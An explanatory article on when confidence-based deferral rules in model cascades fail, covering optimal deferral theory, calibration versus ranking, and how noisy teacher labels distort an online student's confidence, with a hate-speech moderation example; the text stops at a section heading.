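# Why confidence-based deferral rules can fail when models are updated online and training labels are noisy

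## Cascades, confidence scores and learning from a teacher in service

A model cascade is a sequence of machine-learning models ordered from least to most compute per input. Every input goes first to the model that uses the least compute, which either answers it or passes it on, and the last model answers whatever reaches it. Computer-vision engineers built early cascades for object detection, using lightweight classifiers to reject negatives quickly. The design has more recently spread to large language models. Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, distinguish cascading from routing. A router chooses one model based on the query, while a cascade runs the lightest model first and passes the query to the next one only if the answer looks inadequate.

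Cascades are meant to save money. In *Online Cascade Learning for Efficient Inference over Streams*, Nie, Ding and colleagues (2024) found that a server with eight A100 graphics processors took 3.6 seconds to process each document of 8,192 tokens (word pieces). At that speed, processing a million documents an hour would take 1,000 servers and cost more than $30,000 an hour. Suppose a cheap model costs 1 unit per input, a strong model costs 1,000, and the cascade passes 30% of its inputs to the strong model. The average cost is then 1 + 0.3 × 1,000 = 301 units per input, against 1,000 for sending everything to the strong model. With a price gap this wide, almost any input that stops at the cheap model saves money, and the hard part is choosing which inputs can safely stop there.

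In some cascades, the weaker model also learns from the stronger model's answers while the system is running. The weaker model is then the student and the stronger one the teacher.

### Abstaining and deferring

The problem of when to answer and when to abstain is older than cascades of language models. C. K. Chow studied it in 1957 for character recognition, and researchers now study it as selective classification. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define a selective classifier as a classifier h paired with a function g that gives each input x a score. The system outputs h(x) if g(x) is at least a threshold τ, and otherwise abstains. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. Lowering τ raises coverage but usually lowers selective accuracy.

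Deferral extends abstention by sending the input to another model or a person, whose answer then counts. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) give the deferral objective a term for the expert's losses and a penalty for each call. Removing the first term leaves the older abstention problem. That term matters because the best possible deferral rule depends on how likely the expert, here the teacher, is to be right, as well as the student.

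Researchers use "learning to defer" loosely. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes it as learning the predictor and the deferral rule jointly. Soen and colleagues also include the post-hoc case, in which the predictor stays fixed and only the rule is learned. The usual summary of a cascade's performance is the deferral curve, which plots the whole system's accuracy against the share of inputs deferred.

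### A stream of forum posts

Content moderation is a natural use for such a system. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) describe the common practice, in which a model catches the obviously prohibited material and ambiguous cases go to a human moderator. Nie and colleagues put a language model in the moderator's place. One of their four test streams contains 10,703 posts from an online forum, which humans labelled as hateful or not hateful, with 7.95 non-hateful posts for every hateful one. They ask the teacher, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, whether a post contains hate speech and instruct it to answer with one word, yes or no.

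The teacher, GPT-3.5 Turbo, agreed with the human labels on 83.34% of posts and found 83.28% of the hateful ones. Out of 1,000 posts with the dataset's proportions, about 112 are hateful. The teacher would catch about 93 of them, but would also flag about 148 of the 888 harmless posts. About six in ten of its "hateful" labels would therefore contradict the human label, and a student trained on them would learn from that noise. Marking every post "not hateful" would give 88.8% accuracy, higher than the teacher's, but would catch no hateful posts. GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old and a current model might well do better, though some of the disagreement probably comes from people's different views of what counts as hate speech.

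### Three scores from one probability vector

A neural classifier produces one raw number, or logit, f(y) for each class y. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials over all classes k: p(y) = exp(f(y)) / Σ exp(f(k)). With three classes and logits of 1.79, 1.10 and 0, the exponentials are close to 6, 3 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

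Three common scores summarise such a vector:

- The maximum probability is the largest entry, here 0.6. This is what "confidence" means unless another score is named.
- The margin is the gap between the two largest entries, here 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. Ramírez, Lindemann and colleagues (2023), in *Cache & Distil*, take the gap between their logarithms instead, which gives ln 0.6 − ln 0.3 = 0.69.
- The entropy is −Σ p(y) ln p(y). Here the three terms are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, for a total of 0.90. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and for three classes it peaks at ln 3, about 1.10, when the probabilities are equal.

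Deferral rules treat high confidence and a wide margin as signs of a reliable answer, and high entropy as a sign of doubt. These scores can rank two probability vectors differently.

| Probabilities | Maximum | Margin | Log margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 0.95 |

The two inputs have the same maximum probability. The input with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 looks safer by margin because its leading class has no close rival, but more doubtful by entropy because its remaining probability is more evenly spread.

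With only two classes, all the scores rank inputs in the same order. If the larger probability is p, the margin is 2p − 1, and the entropy falls steadily as p rises from 0.5 to 1. A threshold on one score therefore translates exactly into a threshold on another. For example, a confidence of 0.8 corresponds to a margin of 0.6 and an entropy of 0.50 nats. For the forum posts, then, replacing maximum probability with entropy cannot repair a bad ordering.

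Language models that write free text don't choose from a short list of classes, so designers build a confidence score from the probabilities of the output tokens. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) still describes token-level confidence as the established deferral signal for cascades of these models.

### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score can fail in calibration, which concerns its values, or in ranking, which concerns only the order of inputs by score. Rabanser and Papernot call a model perfectly calibrated if, for every t, it is right on a share t of the inputs to which it gives confidence t. For example, a perfectly calibrated student correctly labels 80% of the posts to which it gives confidence 0.8. Good ranking only requires the student to be right more often on inputs with higher scores.

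Suppose a student is right on 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the posts in four equally large groups. If it is calibrated, its confidence scores for the groups are 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. An overconfident student with the same predictions has scores of 0.90, 0.93, 0.96 and 0.99. Both students rank the groups in the same order, so their deferral curves are identical. But with a threshold of 0.85, the calibrated student answers a quarter of the posts and gets 90% of them right, while the overconfident student answers every post and gets 75% right. Raising the overconfident student's threshold to 0.97 would remove the difference.

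The opposite failure also occurs, when scores are calibrated but don't help decide which posts to defer. The program that marks every post "not hateful" could attach a confidence of 0.888 to each verdict and be perfectly calibrated, since it is right 88.8% of the time. Because every post gets the same score, a threshold of 0.85 passes all of them and one of 0.90 defers all of them. Nalisnick and colleagues call this marginal calibration, the weakest form, in which the model treats the whole input space as a single group and reports the overall class frequencies.

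The ranking of the scores therefore determines the deferral curve, and their values determine where a given threshold falls on it. Rabanser and Papernot prove that any correction that preserves the order of the scores leaves the curve unchanged. Temperature scaling, the most widely used correction, divides all logits by one constant T before the softmax, which can reorder inputs when there are more than two classes. At T = 0.5, the tied vectors in the table get different maximum probabilities, 0.78 and 0.82. The effect is usually small. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling reduced calibration error for three kinds of network but barely narrowed the gap to a perfect ordering. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed the gap most.

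If a student model never changes, an operator with some labelled inputs can easily compensate for its miscalibration by tuning the deferral threshold, as in ordinary cascades. *From Deferral to Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes standard deferral functions as optimised offline and static in deployment. Tuning a threshold this way assumes that a confidence of 0.8 will continue to correspond to the same accuracy as it did on the tuning data.

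### One step of an online cascade

In an online cascade, the student keeps training on the teacher's labels while it serves. For example, a student and a teacher might process the forum posts with a confidence threshold of 0.80.

The student gives a post a probability of 0.62 for "not hateful" and 0.38 for "hateful". Its confidence of 0.62 is below the threshold, so the rule defers to the teacher, which classifies the post as hateful. The system marks the post as hateful and stores it with that label in a training set. It then updates the student online by gradient descent, which adjusts the student's parameters in small steps to reduce the error on the stored examples. The student's confidence on the next post is 0.93, so the system returns the student's answer without running the teacher and adds nothing to the training set.

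Nie and colleagues' algorithm follows this outline with a few additions. Their cascade has two students below the teacher: a logistic regression and the 110-million-parameter language model BERT-base. The system sends each post directly to the teacher with a probability that shrinks over time, so that the students have examples to learn from early on. A small network learns when to defer, replacing the fixed threshold. The objective penalizes wrong answers and deferrals, with an adjustable weight that sets how much deferrals count relative to errors.

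Other designs change the student by different means. Ramírez and colleagues collect the teacher's labels and retrain the student after every 1,000 requests, starting each time from the original pre-trained model. They judge the system by online accuracy, which is the accuracy of the answers users receive over the whole run, whether from student or teacher. Wu and colleagues leave the weak model's parameters unchanged. Their strong model writes a reusable strategy for each problem it solves, and the system retrieves strategies for similar problems and adds them to the weak model's prompt. The weak model's confidence on a given question can still shift as the number of stored strategies grows, because its prompt changes.

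### The claim and its source

Nie and colleagues observe that most earlier systems defer based on maximum probability or entropy. They reject both for their own setting, where the models keep changing and the teacher's annotations may be noisy, and write that there "confidence-based deferral rules have been shown to be inadequate". They instead use a correctness predictor, a small network that estimates from the student's probabilities whether the student's answer is wrong.

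They cite only one paper for the inadequacy of confidence-based deferral, and it does not test models that learn from another model's answers during service. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) uses base models that are "pre-trained and fixed" and trains only the deferral rule. In its test of label noise, the training images of 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 were given random labels. A small and a larger image network were trained on this data and then frozen. Learned deferral rules beat the confidence threshold over a wide range of deferral rates, because the threshold kept sending images from the noisy classes to the larger network, which did no better on them. The paper leaves language models to future work and stresses that confidence-based deferral often performs remarkably well.

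The noise also differs. Jitkrittum and colleagues corrupted the labels that both networks learned from, whereas in an online cascade the errors come from the teacher itself and occur on posts that are hard for it to classify. Nie and colleagues' formal analysis assumes that the teacher's top-ranked label is always the true one, so it leaves out these errors. Their correctness predictor also learns from the teacher's labels.

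The claim is therefore a plausible extension of a result about fixed models, but some evidence from a student that changes goes against it. Ramírez and colleagues compared six ways of choosing which inputs to send to the teacher, across four text-classification tasks with periodic retraining. The margin score gave the highest average online accuracy, and wrong labels from the teacher did only moderate harm. The comparison did not include a correctness predictor, so it does not show whether a learned rule would have done better.

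## The best possible deferral rule and what confidence leaves out

When a cascade defers an input, it replaces the student's chance of being right with the teacher's, at the added expense of running the teacher. The student's confidence estimates only the student's chance. To find out how much this omission matters, Jitkrittum and colleagues derived the best deferral rule for a cascade of two fixed models and compared confidence with it. The cheaper model corresponds to the student and the more expensive one to the teacher.

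### Deriving the rule

For an input x, let s(x) be the probability that the student's answer is right and t(x) the probability that the teacher's answer is right. These are probabilities because identical inputs can carry different labels. If 70 out of 100 people would call a forum post hateful, the answer "hateful" is right with probability 0.7. No model outputs s(x) or t(x), and a softmax score is at best an estimate of one of them.

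A deferral rule r sets r(x) = 1 to defer an input and r(x) = 0 to keep the student's answer. The cascade's risk counts its errors and its calls to the teacher:

R(r) = P(student wrong and r = 0) + P(teacher wrong and r = 1) + c · P(r = 1)

The constant c is the penalty for one call, measured in errors. At c = 0.1, ten calls count as much as one wrong answer. Many operators have a cap on the share of inputs they can defer instead of an explicit value for c, but Jitkrittum and colleagues point out that, under mild assumptions, every cap has a corresponding value of c that gives the same best rule.

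Now take a single input. Keeping it has an expected cost of 1 − s(x), and deferring it has an expected cost of 1 − t(x) + c. Deferral therefore changes the cost by

α(x) = s(x) − t(x) + c

The total risk is the student's overall error rate plus the sum of these changes over the deferred inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. Since the rule can choose freely for every input, it reaches the lowest possible total by deferring exactly where α(x) is negative:

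defer when t(x) − s(x) > c

This is Proposition 3.1 of the paper. It generalises a result from *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020), which sets the penalty for deferring to zero and so defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. In a longer cascade, the best model for an input is the one with the lowest sum of error probability and penalty.

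The same algebra puts a price on every other rule. Its excess risk over the best one is

E[(1[r(x) = 1] − 1[α(x) < 0]) · α(x)]

where 1[·] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The difference of the two indicators is zero wherever the rule agrees with the best one. Wherever they disagree, the product is the absolute size of α(x). A mistaken deferral thus costs little if the teacher's advantage is close to the price of the call, and a lot if the two are far apart.

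The best possible deferral rule is best only for a given student and teacher, and training the student differently might help more. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of inputs and an expert who classifies the larger group perfectly. Their classifier can only draw a straight boundary. If it is trained on both groups, it will probably fail to separate the classes in either. If it were trained only on the smaller group, it would do well there, and the deferral rule could send the larger group to the expert.

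### When confidence gives the same deferral curve

An idealised confidence rule defers when s(x) falls below a threshold, while the best rule defers when s(x) − t(x) falls below the threshold −c. Lemma 4.1 shows that if s(x) and s(x) − t(x) rank all inputs the same way, the two rules have the same deferral curve, because they defer the same inputs at any given deferral rate. Jitkrittum and colleagues describe the lemma as an "if and only if" result, but they prove only this direction, and the converse can fail when there are ties. For example, if the teacher's advantage is the same on every input, any order of deferral gives the same accuracy, so the curves match even if the rankings differ.

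The lemma is about s(x), the student's true chance of being right. For a softmax score to match the best curve in this way, it has to rank inputs as s(x) does, and s(x) has to rank them as s(x) − t(x) does. A better confidence score helps only with the first requirement, because the second depends on how the teacher's accuracy varies.

A teacher with constant accuracy always meets the second requirement. If t(x) = 0.9 everywhere, then s(x) − t(x) is s(x) − 0.9, which ranks inputs in the same order as s(x). The teacher's accuracy may also vary, as long as it rises by less than the student's whenever the student's accuracy rises from one input to another. For example, if the student's accuracy goes from 0.5 to 0.7 and the teacher's from 0.8 to 0.9, the teacher's advantage shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2, and the input with lower confidence still gains more from deferral.

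The constant case leads back to Chow's rule for abstention, from which confidence thresholds derive. Suppose a system incurs a loss of c each time it abstains and 1 for each error. The expected loss from answering is 1 minus the probability of the most likely class, so the system should abstain when that probability is at most 1 − c. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule in this form for any number of classes. With c = 0.2, the system answers only if the most likely class has a probability above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this value to illustrate that the rule doesn't need exact probabilities, since the system answers whether the true figure is 0.88 or 0.96.

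*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes a recognition system by the trade-off between its error and rejection rates, much as deferral curves now describe cascades. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow had already covered both a fixed penalty for abstaining and a limit on abstentions in 1957.

The cascade rule reduces to Chow's rule when the teacher is always right. Setting t(x) = 1 turns "defer when t(x) − s(x) > c" into "defer when s(x) < 1 − c". If the teacher's accuracy is instead 0.9 on every input, only the threshold changes, to 0.9 − c. A confidence threshold is therefore an abstention rule applied to a cascade, and it keeps abstention's assumption that the outcome after deferral is equally good for every input. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024) reaches a similar condition for language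 models, showing that a plain threshold is the best strategy when the quality and cost estimates made before running a model contain no information about the particular query.

### A calibrated student that defers the wrong posts

Suppose a forum receives three equally common types of post. Some use slang that the student handles badly and the teacher handles well. Some are so ambiguous that human labellers split evenly, and neither model can do better than chance. The rest are long posts, which the student handles fairly well and the teacher handles better.

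| Type of post | Student's accuracy | Teacher's accuracy | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slang | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Ambiguous | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Long | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.25 |

The student is perfectly calibrated, with confidence scores of 0.55, 0.50 and 0.70. On its own it gets 58.3% of posts right, while the teacher gets 80% right. If an operator can defer only a third of the posts and chooses those with the lowest confidence, the ambiguous posts go to the teacher and accuracy stays at 58.3%. Deferring the slang posts instead would raise accuracy to 71.7%.

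| Share deferred | Lowest confidence first | At random | Largest gain first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| One third | 58.3% | 65.6% | 71.7% |
| Two thirds | 71.7% | 72.8% | 80.0% |
| All | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

Confidence does worse here than choosing posts at random. Recalibration can't help, because the scores already equal the student's true accuracy on each type. Changing the threshold can't help either, because it only moves the operator along the same poor curve. At c = 0.1, the best rule defers the slang and long posts. A confidence threshold that defers two thirds of the posts wrongly defers the ambiguous ones, where α is +0.10, and wrongly keeps the long ones, where α is −0.15. Its excess risk is (0.10 + 0.15) / 3, or about 0.083. The best confidence threshold at this value of c defers every post, which leaves the student unused and gives an excess risk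 of 0.033.

If the teacher were right on 80% of each type, its average would be the same, but the gains would be 0.30 for the ambiguous posts, 0.25 for the slang and 0.10 for the long posts. Ranking by confidence would defer them in that order, so the same student with the same scores would match the best possible curve.

### A specialist teacher

Jitkrittum and colleagues used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, to train a teacher with very uneven accuracy. Of those classes, 119 are breeds or types of dog. The student was MobileNet V2, a small network trained on all classes. The teacher was EfficientNet B0, a larger network trained on all the dog images and either 100%, 4% or 2% of the others. They then measured accuracy on the standard test set at every deferral rate.

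To see how much room there was for improvement, they first compared confidence with a rule that subtracts the student's confidence from the teacher's. The rule is impractical because it runs the teacher on every image. When the teacher was trained on all the images, this rule did little better than confidence. When the teacher's training set included only 4% or 2% of the non-dog images, the rule was clearly better, because it sent the teacher mostly dogs, while the confidence threshold also sent it difficult photographs of everything else.

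Small networks trained to estimate the teacher's advantage from the student's output alone also beat the threshold, mainly at low deferral rates. The student's probability vector contains some of the information needed for this estimate, since it shows whether the predicted class is a kind of dog. Reducing the vector to its largest entry or its entropy discards that information.

Adding the teacher's confidence to the rule may not be enough, even if obtaining it took no extra computation. Jitkrittum and colleagues found that a version of the teacher trained only on dogs could be highly confident about photographs of other things. A rule based on the difference in confidence between the two models may then defer images that the teacher has no chance of classifying correctly. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore recommend training a deferral rule on the probability that the teacher gives to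 the true label, which is low for such images however confident the teacher is.

They also drew calibration plots by sorting the test images into ten groups by 1 minus the student's confidence and plotting how often the student was wrong and the teacher right. Calibration plots don't usually show this event, but it matters more for a deferral rule than the student's error rate, because deferral corrects an answer only when it occurs. 1 minus confidence systematically overestimated how often this happened.

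Some overestimation is unavoidable. A perfectly calibrated student with a confidence of 0.6 is wrong 40% of the time, and the teacher will rarely correct all of those errors. If the teacher corrected half of them at every confidence level and never replaced a right answer with a wrong one, the inputs would stay in the same order and the deferral curve wouldn't suffer. So the plots show that low confidence is a poor measure of how much a deferral will gain, but the deferral curves are better evidence that deferring on low confidence picks the wrong images. The plots also omit the cases in which the student was right and the teacher wrong, which are common with a specialist.

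### Rare classes that become common

The teacher's advantage can also be uneven when the data seen in deployment differ from the training data. Jitkrittum and colleagues created such a shift with long-tailed versions of CIFAR-100, in which common classes kept their 500 training images each and rare classes had only 50. The test set stayed balanced, so when 50 of the 100 classes were rare, they made up 9% of the training images but 50% of the test images. When 75 were rare, the shares were 23% and 75%. The student was an 8-layer residual network and the teacher a 56-layer one, both trained on the same skewed data.

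On the standard, balanced CIFAR-100, learned rules did little or no better than confidence. Their advantage became clearer as the number of rare classes grew. The best was a small network trained to predict the difference between the two models' correctness, which is 1 if only the teacher is right, −1 if only the student is right and 0 otherwise. The teacher was better on rare classes overall, and the learned rule deferred images from those classes to it.

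This experiment mixes two causes. The student learned its probabilities from data in which the rare classes were rarer than in the test, so its confidence may not match its accuracy. The teacher's advantage is also larger on some classes than on others, which would matter even if the student's confidence matched its accuracy perfectly. The curves don't show how much each cause contributes. The dog experiment separates them better because the student was the same in all three versions and only the teacher changed.

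Label noise, the remaining setting in which the paper found confidence wanting, wastes deferrals in the same way as the ambiguous posts.

### Where confidence is hard to beat

The control condition in both series of experiments favoured confidence, or at least did not count against it. When both networks had trained on the full, balanced data, a more elaborate rule could gain little. The same was true of a deliberately mismatched pair on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The student had a single hidden layer of two units, and the teacher was a 56-layer network that made so few errors that its accuracy was close to constant.

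Even when the teacher's performance varies across inputs, accounting for that variation may not improve on a confidence threshold. If nothing in the student's output helps predict where the teacher fails, the best available guess for t(x) is its average, and using that average for every input gives a confidence threshold again. Confidence can therefore be the best practical rule even when it is much worse than the best possible rule.

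Larger language models often help most on inputs where a smaller one is least certain. Narayan, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting on the Edge*, fine-tuned T5 text models of 60 million and 3 billion parameters on six tasks, including film reviews, translation and toxic comments on Wikipedia. On film reviews, the small model's errors that the large one corrected were concentrated among the most uncertain inputs, while the errors that both made were spread over the whole range of uncertainty. When the task was to sort questions into ten topics, the larger models were more accurate only where the small model's accuracy fell below about 75%.

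In that situation a confidence threshold does very well. On one of the datasets the small model was right 93% of the time, and sending the most uncertain 10% of inputs to the large model raised accuracy to 95%. On the Wikipedia comments, a task close to the forum posts, deferring 15% outperformed using the large model alone. The large model did slightly worse than the small one on comments where the small one was confident, so keeping those comments with the small model improved the result as well as saving money. Jitkrittum and colleagues contrast these findings with their own on images.

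Covariances make it possible to say what separates the favourable cases from the others. Let D be 1 for a deferred input and 0 otherwise. Compared with deferring the same share at random, a rule improves accuracy by

Cov(D, student wrong) − Cov(D, teacher wrong)

The first term rewards a rule for deferring the student's errors, and the second penalises it for deferring inputs that the teacher will also get wrong. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that the teacher's term is much smaller in practice, so the student's term alone is a strong indicator of how well a cascade works. In the same experiments, Llama 3.1 405B was less accurate on its own than Llama 3.3 70B but made a better first model because it was better at checking its own answers.

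The teacher's term isn't always small. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, proves a version of the formula that averages over all deferral rates and uses AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that the score carries no information about which answers are right. For a two-model cascade, the average gain over random deferral is

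p₁(1 − p₁)(A₁ − 0.5) − p₂(1 − p₂)(A₂ − 0.5)

where p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies of student and teacher, and A₁ and A₂ are the AUROCs of the student's confidence for the student's and the teacher's correctness. If confidence mostly reflects how hard a question is for any model, A₂ rises along with A₁ and cancels part of the gain. In the forum example A₁ is 0.59 and A₂ is 0.81. The student's confidence says more about the teacher's accuracy than about its own, and the formula gives an average loss of 2.8 percentage points against random deferral.

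Bouchard tested the effect with simulated scores on real answers from eight language models. On a benchmark of competition mathematics, he held A₁ at 0.90, so that the score predicted the student's own errors equally well throughout, and increased the part of the score that came from difficulty shared by all the models. In the two-model cascades chosen for each score, A₂ rose from 0.72 to 0.93, and the average gain over random deferral fell from 2.9 percentage points to −0.7. The chosen models could change from one score to the next, so these figures don't compare results for a single pair.

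With the models' actual confidence scores, the gain was positive on all five of his benchmarks. With average token entropy as the score, it was 2.6 points on TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge, but only 0.3 on mathematics. He also measured how well low confidence identified questions that the student got wrong and the teacher got right. The AUROC was 0.76 on TriviaQA and 0.68 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, but 0.49 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that even the best model failed to answer correctly more than 60% of the time.

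Learned scores added little, even though confidence predicted the benefit of deferring poorly. Bouchard trained two scores on the difference in correctness between the models. The better of the two beat the best untrained confidence score on three benchmarks and lost to it on two, including SimpleQA, and the gap was always less than one percentage point of accuracy.

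## How wrong labels distort the student's confidence

A student trained on a teacher's labels learns to predict those labels, whether or not they are correct. With enough data and a flexible enough model, its probability for "hateful" approaches the share of similar posts that the teacher labels hateful. How far this is from the share that are actually hateful depends on the pattern of the teacher's errors. The errors may be random or more frequent on some posts than on others, or the teacher may mislabel one recognisable type of post nearly every time.

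### Random flips

Let q be the probability that a post is truly hateful, and suppose the teacher flips the true label with probability r, whatever the post. The teacher then calls a post hateful either because it is hateful and the label stays as it is, or because it is harmless and the label flips:

q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r = q(1 − 2r) + r

This is a special case of a lemma by Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, which allows a different flip rate for each class and each input. At r = 0.15, a student that has learned the label frequencies perfectly has these scores:

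| Student's true chance of being right | Student's confidence |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 0.95 | 0.815 |
| 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |

No post can score above 0.85, so a threshold of 0.90 defers every post. The student's answers don't change, because a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5, and the posts keep their order by score. A threshold of 0.78 therefore selects exactly the posts that 0.90 would have selected with clean labels.

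Leaving the threshold at 0.90 lowers accuracy as well as costing money. The teacher is right on 85% of posts, but the student does better than that on the clearer ones because its training averages out random errors over many similar posts. Even if calls to the teacher were free, the best rule would defer only where the student's true chance of being right is below 0.85, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.745. Because the teacher is equally accurate on all kinds of posts, a confidence threshold can still give the best possible deferral curve.

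Finding the new threshold requires an estimate of r, which the teacher's labels alone don't provide. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that uniform noise in the labels used to check calibration changes the measured accuracy but not the confidence. A student that is right on 95% of a group of posts would agree with this teacher on 81.5% of them. Because that is exactly the student's confidence, it would look perfectly calibrated when checked against the teacher's labels.

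Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured the fall in confidence on a real model. They fine-tuned Laya, a text classifier with about 395 million parameters that chooses among named options, on 2,818 examples written and labelled by a language model. In some runs they replaced a share of the training labels with wrong ones. They tested each version on 1,065 new examples with unaltered labels.

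| Training labels replaced | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 93.5% |
| 10%, at random | 86.7% | 82.1% |
| 20%, at random | 83.5% | 71.2% |
| 40%, at random | 78.1% | 53.8% |
| 20%, with a fixed, easily confused option | 79.4% | 72.2% |

Confidence fell much faster than accuracy, so an overconfident model became underconfident. At 10% noise, this change barely affected the most common summary statistic, expected calibration error, which averages the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy regardless of its direction. It was 7.0% for the models trained on clean labels and 6.4% for the one trained on noisy labels. Khan and Misri ran each noise level only once. Their training software also rescaled the probabilities using part of the corrupted data, which may account for some of the fall in confidence.

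### Flip rates that vary between posts

Real teachers make more mistakes on some posts than on others. Suppose the student has learned to answer "not hateful" to two posts. The answer is right with probability 0.95 for post A and 0.80 for post B, but the teacher flips the labels of posts like A 30% of the time and those of posts like B only 5% of the time. The same formula, with each post's own flip rate, gives a confidence of 0.68 for A and 0.77 for B. The student's answers are still the best available, but it is now more confident about B than about A, even though its answer for A is more likely to be right.

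With a threshold of 0.75, the confidence rule would defer A to the teacher and leave B to the student. On A, the teacher is right 70% of the time and the student 95%, so deferral loses 25 percentage points of accuracy. On B, the teacher is right 95% of the time and the student 80%, so deferral would have gained 15 points. The rule gets both decisions wrong because erratic labels lower the student's confidence on the posts where the teacher is least reliable.

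Menon and colleagues state the general result. If f(x) is the flip rate for input x, and f(x) is always below one half, the true probability of a class exceeds t exactly when its probability under the noisy labels exceeds

t + f(x)(1 − 2t)

At t = 0.5, the equivalent threshold on the noisy scores does not depend on the flip rate, which is why the student can still learn the right answers. At t = 0.9, it is 0.9 − 0.8f(x), which gives 0.86 for posts with a flip rate of 5% and 0.66 for those with a rate of 30%, so no single threshold on the noisy scores works for both.

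Some noise that varies with the input still preserves the order. Menon and colleagues prove this for a broad class of noise in which the flip rate is highest where the true label is most uncertain and falls as the label becomes clearer. They consider this a reasonable description of human annotators, who make more mistakes on harder cases. The condition fails for posts A and B because the teacher makes more errors on the clearer one.

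Their theorem concerns the order of posts from least to most likely to be hateful. Comparing confidence across the two classes requires more than getting that order right. If a teacher often flags harmless posts but rarely misses hateful ones, the student's confidence in "not hateful" drops relative to its confidence in "hateful", even if the flip rate is constant within each class. GPT-3.5 Turbo mislabelled about 16.7% of each class in Nie and colleagues' forum posts, so its labels there don't have this imbalance.

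Evidence on how much such noise harms a confidence rule comes mainly from studies of abstention. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (2025) tested a logistic regression on a medical dataset in which 20% of the labels were wrong, at rates that depended on the class. The model abstained on 40% of the cases. Choosing those cases by a measure of ambiguity that accounts for the noise gave 6.6% less error on the remaining cases than choosing them by predicted probability.

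### Errors that the student learns as facts

When the teacher is wrong more often than right on a type of post that the student can recognise, the student tends to learn the wrong label. Suppose 95% of the posts in a certain dialect are harmless, and the teacher flips the labels on 90% of the harmless posts and 90% of the hateful ones. The share labelled harmless is then 0.95 × (1 − 1.8) + 0.9 = 0.14. The student learns to call these posts hateful with a confidence of 0.86, but it is right only 5% of the time.

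With a threshold of 0.80, the system returns this answer without consulting the teacher. Raising the threshold to 0.90 doesn't recover the right answers either, because the system then consults the teacher, which is wrong on 90% of these posts. Checking the student against the teacher's labels doesn't reveal the problem, since the student agrees with them about as often as its confidence implies.

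The flip rate in this example is invented, but the direction of the error is realistic. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) had 19 models from nine organisations rate the same content written in African American English and in standard American English. All 19 rated the African American English version as less professional, and the models judged it angrier and more toxic. A shift in ratings doesn't necessarily flip most labels, but an operator can't expect to remove the bias by switching to another teacher.

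*Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (Lu and Smith, 2025) examines how a teacher model's errors pass to its student. The student, a small language model called RoBERTa, was fine-tuned on labels from either human annotators or the teacher, Qwen2.5, in versions with 3 and 7 billion parameters. On film reviews, accuracy was nearly the same with human labels (93.8%) as with labels from the 7-billion-parameter teacher (93.0%). On tweets containing hate speech or merely offensive language, accuracy fell from 91.1% with human labels to 83.9% with the teacher's. Macro-F1, a score that gives rare and common classes equal weight, fell further, from 75.2 to 56.5. Lu and Smith examined the errors by hand and found that both teacher and student did consistently worse on the rare classes.

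They explain why more labels don't help by splitting the student's expected error into two parts:

error ≈ KL(P ‖ P_S) + E[KL(P_S ‖ P̂)]

KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. P stands for the true label probabilities, P_S for the teacher's and P̂ for the student's. More labels shrink the second term by bringing the student closer to the teacher, but the first term doesn't depend on the student. Lu and Smith did not measure the students' confidence, but the same reasoning applies to it, since a student that matches P_S is as confident as the teacher even where the teacher is wrong.

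A student learns to make confident mistakes only if some feature of the input indicates where the label will be wrong. A predictable wrong label isn't enough. In the last row of Khan and Misri's results, the wrong label for each class was always the one that clean models most often confused with the correct label. This lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, more than twice as much as the same amount of random noise did. But Khan and Misri chose the affected examples at random, and about 80% of each class kept its correct label, so the model remained underconfident on average.

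### How structured language models' errors are

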